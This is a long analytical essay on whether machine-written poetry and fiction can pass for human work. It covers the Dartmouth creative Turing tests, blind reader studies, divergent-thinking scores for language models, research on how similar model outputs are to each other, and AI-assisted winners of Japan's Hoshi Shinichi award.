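Generating a poem takes about ten minutes on a laptop. A language model that writes from left to right can't easily ensure a rhyme at the tenth syllable, and writing backwards avoids this problem. In 2022 Agnew and colleagues found that GPT-3, a far larger model from OpenAI, still did poorly at poetry, partly because it processed pieces of words and so had little information about how the words sounded. They expected the best improvements to come from building in human judgement. Three years later GPT-5 wrote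 Holyoak's rhyming quatrains from a short prompt.

The Duke program almost guaranteed metre and rhyme but not sense, because it composed the fourteen lines independently and no thought continued from one to the next. The prompt influenced only the rhyme words, and only slightly. In the sonnet for "love" these are *all*, *crawl*, *ability*, *me*, *doubt*, *throughout*, *lined*, *mind*, *glorify*, *my*, *light*, *night*, *game* and *name*, and few readers would guess the prompt from them. One line breaks off at "in the midst of my", because the program had already chosen "my" to rhyme with "glorify", and the next line starts afresh without supplying the missing noun.

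The program also repeats itself. The phrase "eastern game" appears in both the "love" sonnet and a poem for "sad", and four of the eight poems in the paper have a line ending in "game". Benhardt and colleagues don't give the judges' reasons, but a judge would have needed little more than these flaws to identify the poems as machine-written. Turing's examiner would have identified the program even sooner, since it could not explain its choice of words. Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who taught the class, said in Duke Chronicle's *Scientific sonnets* (2018) that such programs repeat and combine patterns in their data and "are not intelligent".

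### Stories, dance music and an accompanist

The short-story contest went almost as badly as the sonnet contest. In 2016 three judges, including David Cope, the composer who created Emmy, read eight stories by people and three by machines. One machine story, written for the prompt "thesaurus", fooled one judge, one vote short of a pass. The organizers awarded no first prize but gave $1,000 to Judy Malloy for a program that shuffled prewritten sentences into new versions of a story about a party. For 2017 they asked only for an ending of 300 to 500 words to a story that a person had begun, but nobody entered. In 2018 they switched to children's stories.

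Programs came closer to passing as human in the dance music contest. Three human DJs and three programs each played for ten minutes, hidden from a crowd of more than a hundred people who danced and voted by text message. To pass, a program needed half the voters to judge it human. The three got 39, 38 and 28 per cent, though one reached half in a separate online poll. These figures are hard to interpret because Dartmouth's results don't include the votes for the human DJs. A score of 39 per cent would be close to human performance if the real DJs got 55 per cent, but far from it if they got 95. The task also required less invention than writing sonnets, since the programs selected and mixed existing tracks. Rockmore's explanation for the closer result was that listeners had grown used to computer-generated sounds in pop music.

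Music Plus One, by Christopher Raphael of Indiana University, was the only 2017 winner to pass. It competed in the accompaniment category, where a human soloist played a set piece expressively and the program had to respond to that performance as a human partner would. This task is demanding, but it differs from composing. The rules in the Neukom Institute's *Turing Tests in the Creative Arts* let an entry play an accompaniment from a score fixed in advance, so it could pass on timing and responsiveness without composing any music. A sonnet program had to supply all the words, and three judges could reread them as often as they liked. In the companion category for dance partners, a Georgia Tech laboratory won first place as the only entrant.

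### After 2018

The 2018 round seems to have been the last. Miller (2020), in *All of the Rules of Jazz*, still called it the most recent, and Dartmouth doesn't appear to have announced or explained the prize's end. Nobody collected the $5,000 or the $2,000 for a sonnet that passed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so the kind of model that now writes most machine verse was probably never entered.

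## Blind tests of machine poetry and fiction

Dartmouth's judges recognised every machine sonnet in 2016. In most blind tests since 2024, readers have failed to tell a language model's poems from a person's, and they have often liked the model's better. Professional training affects readers' preferences. In the most detailed experiment so far, which used prose, writers from graduate programmes strongly preferred human work to what a model wrote from a prompt. They leaned towards the model's writing only after researchers had fine-tuned the model on one author's complete works.

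### Readers who score below chance

The best-known of these tests is already dated, because it used ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, chose ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and took five fairly short and not very famous poems by each. They asked ChatGPT for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality. Lay readers each saw the ten poems for one poet and marked each poem as human or AI. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time.

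The paper's sample size of 16,340 is the number of judgements, not people. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people took part and read ten poems each. The study used only a hundred poems, so about 160 people judged each one. The average is therefore very reliable for those poems but less so for poetry in general, since ten other poets or another batch of imitations might have given a different figure.

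Readers scored 46.6 per cent, where guessing would have scored about 50. With this many judgements, a shortfall of 3.4 points is more than eight times the usual random error, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery think many of them mistook a poem's difficulty for the incoherence of a machine. The poem they most often took for AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", according to Smithsonian magazine. One reader, looking for the felt emotion that Jefferson's oration had stressed seventy-five years earlier, complained in capitals that it didn't "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS".

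*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) argues that anyone who downloads the poems can see the difference between ChatGPT's and the human poets'. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noticed that ChatGPT had used very few verse forms. He proposed a crude rule: a poem is the machine's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88 per cent of the machine's poems and about the same share of the human poets'. Davis already knew who had written each poem when he devised the rule, which inflates its accuracy, but it also correctly classified 85 per cent of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse.

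The rule fails on sonnets because all five real Shakespeare poems and all five imitations were sonnets, and it labels all ten as machine-written. To tell them apart, a reader would have had to judge the words.

Davis couldn't find an original thought, metaphor or phrase in the machine's fifty poems, with the arguable exception of a "Chaucer" tale about a greedy merchant. He lists bad lines such as "That helps us to cope and to cope". Some of the better lines were copied. One of the machine's Chaucer poems is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of its Dickinson poems starts with a whole stanza of hers. A reader who recognised the Chaucer and answered "human" was marked wrong. One poem in a hundred can't have moved the average by more than a percentage point, but the copied Chaucer would fail any process standard that rules out copying.

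Davis accepts that people liked the machine's poems. About nine in ten of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds didn't know their assigned poet. For such readers, he says, preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. He suspects they would have liked Longfellow, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more than they liked Eliot and Plath. Readers showed similar tastes in the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. Davis quotes George Orwell's summary, in which the students praised some "completely spurious bombast" and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne.

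Davis expects that people would score very high if they first saw five examples of each kind. Porter and Machery's readers had no such practice, so the test measured their assumptions about AI poetry as much as their ability to recognize it. They may have expected a machine's poems to be cold and garbled, but ChatGPT's were warm and tidy. Experience with poetry didn't measurably help them, perhaps because it had taught them nothing about ChatGPT's writing.

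A later experiment bears out the point about verse form. Béchard (2025), in *The Pen and the Processor*, a Harvard thesis by a novelist, paired human poems with versions by GPT-4 and asked readers which of the two was the AI's. GPT-4 tended to write in four-line stanzas, and Béchard thought this would give it away, so he moved its stanza breaks to match the human poem. He varied how much GPT-4 knew about the original:

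- In one version it saw the whole poem and imitated it closely.
- In another it worked from a detailed description of the poem.
- In the last it had only the subject, in six words or fewer, and a rough length.

In all, 135 people took one of these three tests. They were best at spotting GPT-4's poem when it had been given only the subject, and still beat chance when it had been given the description. With the close imitations, they mistook the human poem for the AI's more than half the time. But those imitations sometimes reused the original's words and sentence structures, so they passed partly because of the human poet's work.

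The result might have been specific to English, which dominates the text used to train language models, so Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) tested Czech poetry in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*. They cut sixteen published poems at a natural break, gave the first part to GPT-4.5 Preview, asked for one more stanza and used its first answer unedited. Each of 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, judged whether sixteen stanzas were the machine's or the poet's own continuation. The readers were right 45.8 per cent of the time overall, 51.4 per cent on nonsense verse and 40.2 per cent on modern poems.

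That last figure is far below chance, possibly because readers rated the machine's modern stanzas as making more sense than the poets' and tended to credit people with the stanzas that made sense. Readers of Plath and Eliot had made much the same mistake. Neither a reader's confidence nor a background in poetry was related to accuracy, though only nine of the 126 readers described their background as advanced or professional. Single stanzas are also a harsh test for a human poet, because a stanza from the middle of a poem can puzzle readers who haven't read the rest.

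### Labels and ratings

The Czech readers gave an average liking score of 2.3 to stanzas they believed were written by humans and 1.0 to those they believed were written by AI, although they liked the AI's stanzas more (2.0 against 1.4 for the human ones). Marklová and colleagues can't tell whether readers disliked a poem because it seemed machine-made or decided it was machine-made because they thought it was bad.

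Experimenters can separate the effect of a poem from the effect of its label by assigning the labels themselves. In a second experiment, Porter and Machery had 696 people rate poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and originality. They told a third of them that the poems were written by humans, a third that they were written by AI, and the rest nothing. People who were told the poems were human gave higher ratings than those who were told they were AI, regardless of who had written them. People who were told nothing rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the human poets' poems.

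*The human-authorship halo* (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial anecdote in dozens of styles. Judges chose between a Queneau exercise and GPT-4's attempt at the same one. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. GPT-4's text won more often under Queneau's name than under its own.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports average ratings for short fiction of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they would also fit a modest penalty for AI. Labels probably matter more in some settings than others, and a contest can't rely on results from a blind test if it reveals who wrote each entry.

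### When an experiment finds no difference

*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month poetry workshop in Hebrew with GPT-4. In each session the researchers introduced a principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the lesson for use in later sessions. They never retrained it, so everything it carried forward was text in its prompt. At their request it chose a pen name, Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher published a collection of its poems. It couldn't write a sonnet because it didn't learn to keep regular metre and rhyme.

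Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged six poems each, three by the machine and three by established poets, without knowing the split. They labelled the human poems as human in 81 of 150 judgements (54 per cent) and the machine poems as human in 78 of 150 (52 per cent). Tohar and colleagues reported this result under the heading "Machine poetry is indistinguishable from human poetry".

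Their evidence is weaker than the heading suggests. They looked for a difference and didn't find one, but a small experiment can easily miss a difference that exists. The confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. They calculate it in several ways, and one of the narrower versions runs from 10.5 points in the machine's favour to 14.5 points in the human poets'. So the experiment couldn't rule out that readers in general would label 58 per cent of the human poems as human and 46 per cent of the machine's, which would be a real but modest ability to tell them apart.

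Showing that two things are equal takes a different design. The researchers decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, say five points either way, and the whole confidence interval has to fall inside those limits. The readers needed are then roughly

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.439 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 296

where 0.439 is how much the difference varied from one reader to another in this experiment (its standard deviation), 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval, and 0.05 is the five-point limit. So it would take about 300 readers instead of 50, and more than that if the average difference didn't come out at exactly zero.

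The choice of poems also matters. GPT-4 wrote thirty for the test, and the researchers picked twenty, avoiding near-duplicates and spreading the topics; they lost two to recording problems. They don't say they chose the best ones, but someone who had read all thirty might have noticed the repetition, which is one sign of machine writing.

*Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, July 2026) has a different statistical problem. The study collected 320 evaluations from sixteen people. The human poems came from eleven authors, some of whom post on social media. The machine poems came from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 3-32B, each of which was given two examples of the work of the poet it was to imitate. The judges were right 44.7 per cent of the time, and the researchers take this as support for Porter and Machery.

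Of those 320 evaluations, 240 were of machine poems, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 75 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and it is better to consider the machine and human poems separately. The judges correctly identified 45.4 per cent of the machine poems and 42.5 per cent of the human ones. These average 44 per cent, against the 50 expected from guessing, but with so few judges this difference is too small to rule out guessing.

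It is also unclear what counted as a judge's verdict. Judges rated how likely each poem was to be AI-generated on five separate counts, such as clarity and originality, but were never asked for an overall answer, a limitation that Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. They presumably derived the verdicts from the five ratings. Pairs of judges who read the same poem reached the same verdict only 35.7 per cent of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the verdicts may have involved more than a choice between two answers.

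Biswas and colleagues also gave the whole collection of 5,970 poems to Gemma 4-31B, a Google language model, without labelled examples. It classified 90 per cent correctly, including 80 per cent of the human poems. (Always answering "machine" would again have scored about 75 per cent.) When it correctly recognised a human poem, the reason it gave was most often irregular grammar, spelling or text-speak. As with Davis's rule, the texts differed in ways that most readers missed or misread, so a claim that machine poems are "indistinguishable" from human ones needs to specify who was judging them.

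### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

Few of the judges in the studies described so far had professional training in writing. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who had earlier found professional short stories far better than machine-written ones, built a large experiment on prose around people with such training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) both describe the experiment, using the same writers and texts but different panels of lay judges.

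Twenty-eight writers produced the human passages, and all but one were students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each passage had to imitate one of fifty celebrated authors in up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of another real passage, which they had to recreate in that author's style without seeing the original. In the summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, for instance, a narrator buys a video recorder to tape the news on 11 September 2001 and keeps watching a woman leap from the North Tower. The writers could choose their authors, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage. Three writers imitated each author, which made 150 passages.

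The models did the same task in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same packet as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each of thirty living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained the model to produce the author's passage from its summary, excluding the test passage from the training. The median cost of tuning a model and generating text with it was $81 per author.

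Judges read two passages written from the same summary, one by a human and one by a machine, and chose the better written one. They did not know that either was a machine's. In a separate task, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. Three experts read each pair, and in the 2026 paper so did five lay judges from a panel of 131 college-educated people in Britain and the United States. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the majority chose the machine's passage.

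| Judges | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Fine-tuned, quality | Fine-tuned, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3 | 28.0 | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| Lay judges | 56.0 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 80.0 |

Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the model had only a prompt, but they preferred the machine's passage in 62.2 per cent once the model had the author's books.

The lay judges leaned towards the machine on quality both times. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that the judges "consistently preferred AI writing", which slightly overstates the result. With prompted models, the 56 per cent preference on quality is close enough to an even split that it could be chance, and the human passages did slightly better on style. The revised version of the 2025 paper has 516 lay judges and clearer results. They favoured the prompted models on quality but had no preference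 on style, and they favoured the fine-tuned models on both. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's.

The experts' change of heart is real but smaller than it sounds, because majority voting magnifies a preference. A single expert picked the fine-tuned passage as the better written 58 per cent of the time. If three such experts vote independently, the chance that at least two of them pick it is

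0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42 ≈ 0.62

which is the published figure. The same arithmetic turns an individual preference for human writing of just under 74 per cent into nearly 83. On style the experts had fewer doubts and chose the fine-tuned passage 74 per cent of the time as individuals.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by removing the recognisable style of chatbot prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts liked a prompted passage less the more machine-like Pangram rated it, while lay judges hardly minded. Clichés explained about a sixth of the experts' aversion, and their effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

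### What the reversal depends on

The lay and expert panels valued different qualities in a passage. Lay judges praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were so unbearably long, though Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often cited a particular image or how a narrator's voice revealed character.

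The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay judges did. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On quality, the experts reached 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. The larger lay panel reached 0.08 and 0.12. A lay average can still be reliable if enough people contribute to it, but it combines the judgments of people who want different things. One lay judge's verdict is a poor guide to another's, so a contest with three lay judges would be decided mostly by chance.

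The experts' agreement doesn't make them right. They were all in the United States, mostly between 25 and 35, and had come through similar programmes, so they may share a taste in style as well as a skill. A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them which passages were the machine's, and some lost confidence in their standards. One was "pretty horrified". Another admitted looking mainly for readability and wondered whether that had meant choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one. If so, experts who judge passages in batches of ten may read a little like lay judges.

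The human competitors were good, but they were students imitating the authors. The researchers decided against using the original passages because judges might know them or find them online. An expert who preferred the machine's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to a student's was therefore not comparing it with Robinson's own writing. The students worked from twenty samples and whatever they remembered, while the fine-tuned model had trained on the author's complete works, on average 583 times as much of the author's text as the prompt contained. A novelist writing in her own voice might have been a much stronger opponent.

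Better human writers may be harder for a machine to beat only when the judges are experts. Porter and Machery used poems by some of the greatest poets in English, and lay readers preferred those by ChatGPT 3.5. When readers mostly reward clarity, a more demanding writer can be easier to beat, so beating Shakespeare with lay judges may be less impressive than beating an MFA student with other MFA students as judges.

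Editing also helped the machine a little. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a fine-tuned model try again when it repeated phrases from the original or left out part of the summary, though they didn't generate many passages and keep the best. They then ran its passages through GPT-4o to correct grammar, spelling and "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". The students had no copy-editor. In a Robinson pair that the 2026 paper prints, the student's narrator wants "to put a status out there" in the woods, where "status" should be "statue". One slip wouldn't decide a contest, and the machine's version is more striking anyway, with an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". But small advantages matter when individual experts are at 58 per cent.

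The other blind tests differed in how they selected and edited the machine's output. Porter and Machery and the Czech researchers used the first outputs, Tohar and colleagues removed near-duplicates, and Béchard moved the stanza breaks. Holyoak chose which of his own poems to compare with GPT-5's, which favoured the human. Results are most meaningful when the same rules for selection and editing apply to the human and machine work, but so far this has rarely been the case.

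The summaries are another reason for caution. They supplied the events, the characters and often the images, so the experiment tested wording. In the Robinson example, both versions have a berry, a woman called Sylvie who has disappeared, and a statue that recalls Lot's wife, because the original had them. Wording is a large part of literary skill, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model could have thought of the statue. The passages, at 450 words, were also too short to test plot.

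The experts preferred the machine's writing only after fine-tuning. Each of the thirty fine-tuned models was a targeted system, trained to write like one person and then tested on writing like that person. The three general-purpose models lost badly with the same judges, but they date from 2024, and newer ones may have shed some of the habits that the experts disliked. The 82.7 per cent figure applies only to those three models with that prompt. A new test would be needed to find out whether trained writers would still prefer the students' work to that of a current model working from the prompt alone.

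## Originality across many works

A program that can write only one good sonnet could do well in most blind tests, because each mark depends on a single poem. If a hundred experts each read one of its poems and give it nine out of ten, the program averages nine whether it wrote a hundred different sonnets or printed the same one a hundred times. Even with the repeated sonnet, it would outscore a poet who wrote a hundred different ones and averaged eight.

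Riedl's evaluator keeps adding constraints, so they would catch a program that printed the same poem every time, but might miss one that used the same image in every poem. The Duke program reused its "eastern game" despite Dartmouth's rule against stored sonnets.

Repetition makes a poem weaker evidence of intelligence without making the poem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligent writer is three times as likely as an unintelligent one to produce a good sonnet. Three good sonnets with nothing in common then multiply the odds of intelligence by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, if each is an independent test. Three near-copies multiply the odds by little more than 3, because whatever produced the first could easily produce the others. The extra copies are therefore poor evidence of a general ability to have new ideas.

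### Two tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists call the ability to give many different answers to an open question *divergent thinking*. One common measure is the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for uses of an everyday object. Given "paper", someone might suggest folding it into a hat, using it for origami and writing a note on it. That person scores 3 for fluency, one for each use. *The impact of binaural beats on creativity* explains that the flexibility score is only 2, because the hat and the origami both count as folding.

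Originality is harder to score, since it usually depends on how rare an answer is among the other people tested. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone. Few people had thought of this use a decade earlier, but by the time of the paper it was one of the most common responses.

They proposed a quicker test that a computer can score, the Divergent Association Task (DAT). It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and most people finish in about a minute and a half. The scoring program keeps the first seven valid words and looks up a vector for each, much as the Duke program did when it chose rhymes. It then calculates a distance for each of the 21 possible pairs:

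distance = 100 × (1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors)

The score is the average distance between each pair of words. One person's list was *bag*, *bee*, *burger*, *feast*, *office*, *shoes*, *tree*. Bags and shoes often turn up in the same contexts, so they are only 50 apart, while *feast* and *office* are 92 apart. The 21 distances give a score of 78, which is about average. A list of body parts scored 50, while the list *hippo*, *jumper*, *machinery*, *prickle*, *tickets*, *tomato*, *violin* scored 95.

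Neither test strongly predicts who will write good poems. Olson and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between DAT scores and flexibility or originality on the full Alternate Uses Task. But *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which Alternate Uses scores correlate at only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievements.

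### The average person and the most creative

Early comparisons of people and models on such tests reached contradictory results, which *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes to differences in method. For instance, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found GPT-4 more original than the study's 151 human participants.

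Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, used a far larger sample. They compared the DAT scores of 100,000 people, balanced for age and sex, with those of 500 lists from each of a range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people.

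The top half of human scores is a demanding comparison because, if scores follow a bell curve, its average is higher than about 79 per cent of all scores. At its best setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72 per cent of individual human scores but below the top half's average.

Newer models have probably narrowed the gap with the highest-scoring people, and may have closed it. Schapiro and colleagues report an average of 91.7 for GPT-5.4, against a human average of 78.4, but didn't compare it with the top human scores. Those can be roughly estimated by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, which puts the average of the top tenth about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. That average would be about 89.5 in Olson and colleagues' first sample, and about 92.4 among the 26,585 people tested by Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing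 Returns in Divergent Creativity*. GPT-5.4's average falls between these two estimates. Zhuo and colleagues also gave the test to 35 models and found that scores rose with model size, but by less and less.

It's doubtful that a high score means much for a machine. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short program that picks words far apart in the table of vectors, and it averaged 94.1. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used a different set of vectors, less easily distorted by rare words, and found that no family of models beat nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. They proposed a version of the test in which the words must also fit a cue such as "unity", a requirement that random nouns would fail.

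Yet Schapiro and colleagues found that, across dozens of models, scores on the original DAT correlated with results on all three of their creative-writing benchmarks (0.49, 0.76 and 0.61). The correlations held when they controlled for general ability. Language models judged the writing in two of the three benchmarks. Scores on Nakajima and colleagues' version of the test did not predict results on any of the seven benchmarks in the study.

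### Quasars and oceans

GPT-5.4's high average came from very similar lists. It included "quasar" in 39 of 40, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of them.

The last comparison is a little unfair, because it sets 500 answers from one model against answers from 100,000 different people. The model has no memory of its earlier lists each time it answers. Nobody can test a person that way, but someone who forgot each attempt might also keep repeating a favourite word. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the model differs from an individual person, though it is the right one for predicting what happens when many people give the same request to the same model.

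Schapiro and colleagues distinguish *point creativity*, the ability to give one answer that connects distant ideas, from *distributional creativity*, the ability to give different answers when asked repeatedly. Models' scores on the DAT, which measures point creativity, had correlations of 0.30 and 0.06 with two benchmarks of variety in answers to open-ended requests. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The first was based on only 25 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6, and a moderate link remains possible. The quasars are better evidence that a model can have one ability without the other.

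### How similar are the answers?

Doshi and Hauser state the worry in the title of their 2024 paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Marklová and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that found English machine-written poetry less diverse than human poetry in several respects, with too little rhyme and too much similarity in meaning.

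Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known case that models also resemble each other. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used another program to turn each answer into a vector, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between pairs of answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

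Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of this work with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for metaphors on twelve topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so models still repeat themselves. The researchers object to the original baseline, which was pairs of answers to different requests. Such answers share no subject, so almost any two answers to the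 same request will look alike by comparison. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers to one request that contain different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In Jiang and colleagues' data, such pairs typically scored about 0.7.

Against this baseline, the effect is smaller but still present. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported 61 per cent among all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a word-selection method meant to increase variety. Pairs of answers to the same request are therefore two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as pairs with different ideas.

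Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read each metaphor and record what it compared time to, a method that doesn't use vectors. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the newer models' answers and in 90.2 per cent of the older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared. A weaver appeared in 13.6 and 3.3 per cent. This corrects the claim that the answers form two clusters, but it is hardly evidence that the models are more inventive. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics, though. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for about 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

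### Genre, prompting and training

People also reuse the same images. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and roses would recur across a hundred human love sonnets. A writer who works within a genre accepts most of its conventions, which Boden called exploratory creativity. Models that repeatedly compare time to a river may simply reflect human habit.

Jiang and colleagues can't rule this out because they collected no human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. So nobody in this dispute has shown that people would give more varied answers to these requests than models do. People's answers are clearly more varied on the DAT, but its instructions include avoiding obvious answers, which a request for a metaphor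 doesn't include.

Haiku offer a partial check, since by tradition they centre on images from nature. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the words in human haiku were further apart in meaning than those in haiku by GPT-4 and two weaker models, and that people seemed to stray further from nature. The models may have scored lower partly because they followed the genre's rules more closely. But the measure compares words within a single poem, so it can't show whether one haiku resembles another.

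Better prompts might also bring out more variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, and all five produced more varied answers. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised a measure of how many independent directions the answers vary in, calculated across all 15 models, from about 44 to 120.

The count of ideas changed much less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would produce the same spread, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about 40 per cent of the new answers, twice as many as before, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether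 the metaphors were good.

Another option is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeated itself less and scored higher on the DAT at higher temperatures. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept listing "justice" even at the highest temperature that Schapiro and colleagues requested.

Jiang and colleagues also want developers to change how they train models, so that users don't have to work to get varied output. They didn't test such a change, and the best evidence here about training is about how variety gets lost. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. In 40 lists of ten words, the models used an average of 296 different words before tuning and 97 after. Their average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, so a developer who scored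 each list separately would have seen an improvement.

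## Machine-written entries in literary prizes

A literary prize goes to a single text, so its judges don't need to consider whether the author could write a different one. These prizes weren't set up to test machines, but many hide authors' names from the judges, and some entrants have used language models since the models became widely available. When such an entry wins an anonymously judged prize, the judges have unknowingly taken part in a blind test.

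Dartmouth's judges were trying to identify machine-written sonnets, while the judges of a literary prize are looking for a good story. Dartmouth's organizers also ran the programs themselves and kept every sonnet. The organizers of a literary prize receive a finished text and usually have to rely on the entrant's account of how it was written.

### Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award

The newspaper company Nikkei founded the Hoshi Shinichi award in 2013 for fiction based on scientific ideas, and allowed machine entries from the beginning. Under Nikkei's rules, a non-human entrant must have a guardian or agent the organizers can contact, and the judges receive no personal details about entrants. A Japanese research team entered an AI-generated work for the 2016 awards, according to Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission* (2016).

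For years, machine-written entries were a curiosity. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), which announced the winners of the thirteenth Hoshi Shinichi Award, reports that the organizers recognised 491 of 2,107 entries as partly the work of AI. The previous year's count was 93 of 1,657. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the winner of the million-yen Grand Prix.

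Three of the four writers used AI, but that does not mean it wrote their stories. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes for works with known or suspected AI use, describes what each writer did. Shamizui, who won the Grand Prix with "Genome Tower", apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi started with material from ChatGPT, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added a passage on gene editing. En Shijima said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing".

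The numbers are also too small to show that AI helped. Suppose that a quarter of the entrants in the general division had used it, and that their stories were no better or worse than the rest. At least three of the four winners would then be AI users about one time in twenty:

4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.05

The apparent advantage for AI users depends on counting a writer who asked AI for the name of a disease. Without that story, two of the four winners used AI, and under the same assumptions at least two would have done so about a quarter of the time.

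In October 2025 the novelist Ran Satomi wrote in *小説部門：講評* that only a tiny number of Japanese literary prizes seemed to allow generative AI. The contest he was judging had no rule about it. He thought judges could never catch every cheat, and chose to assume good faith.

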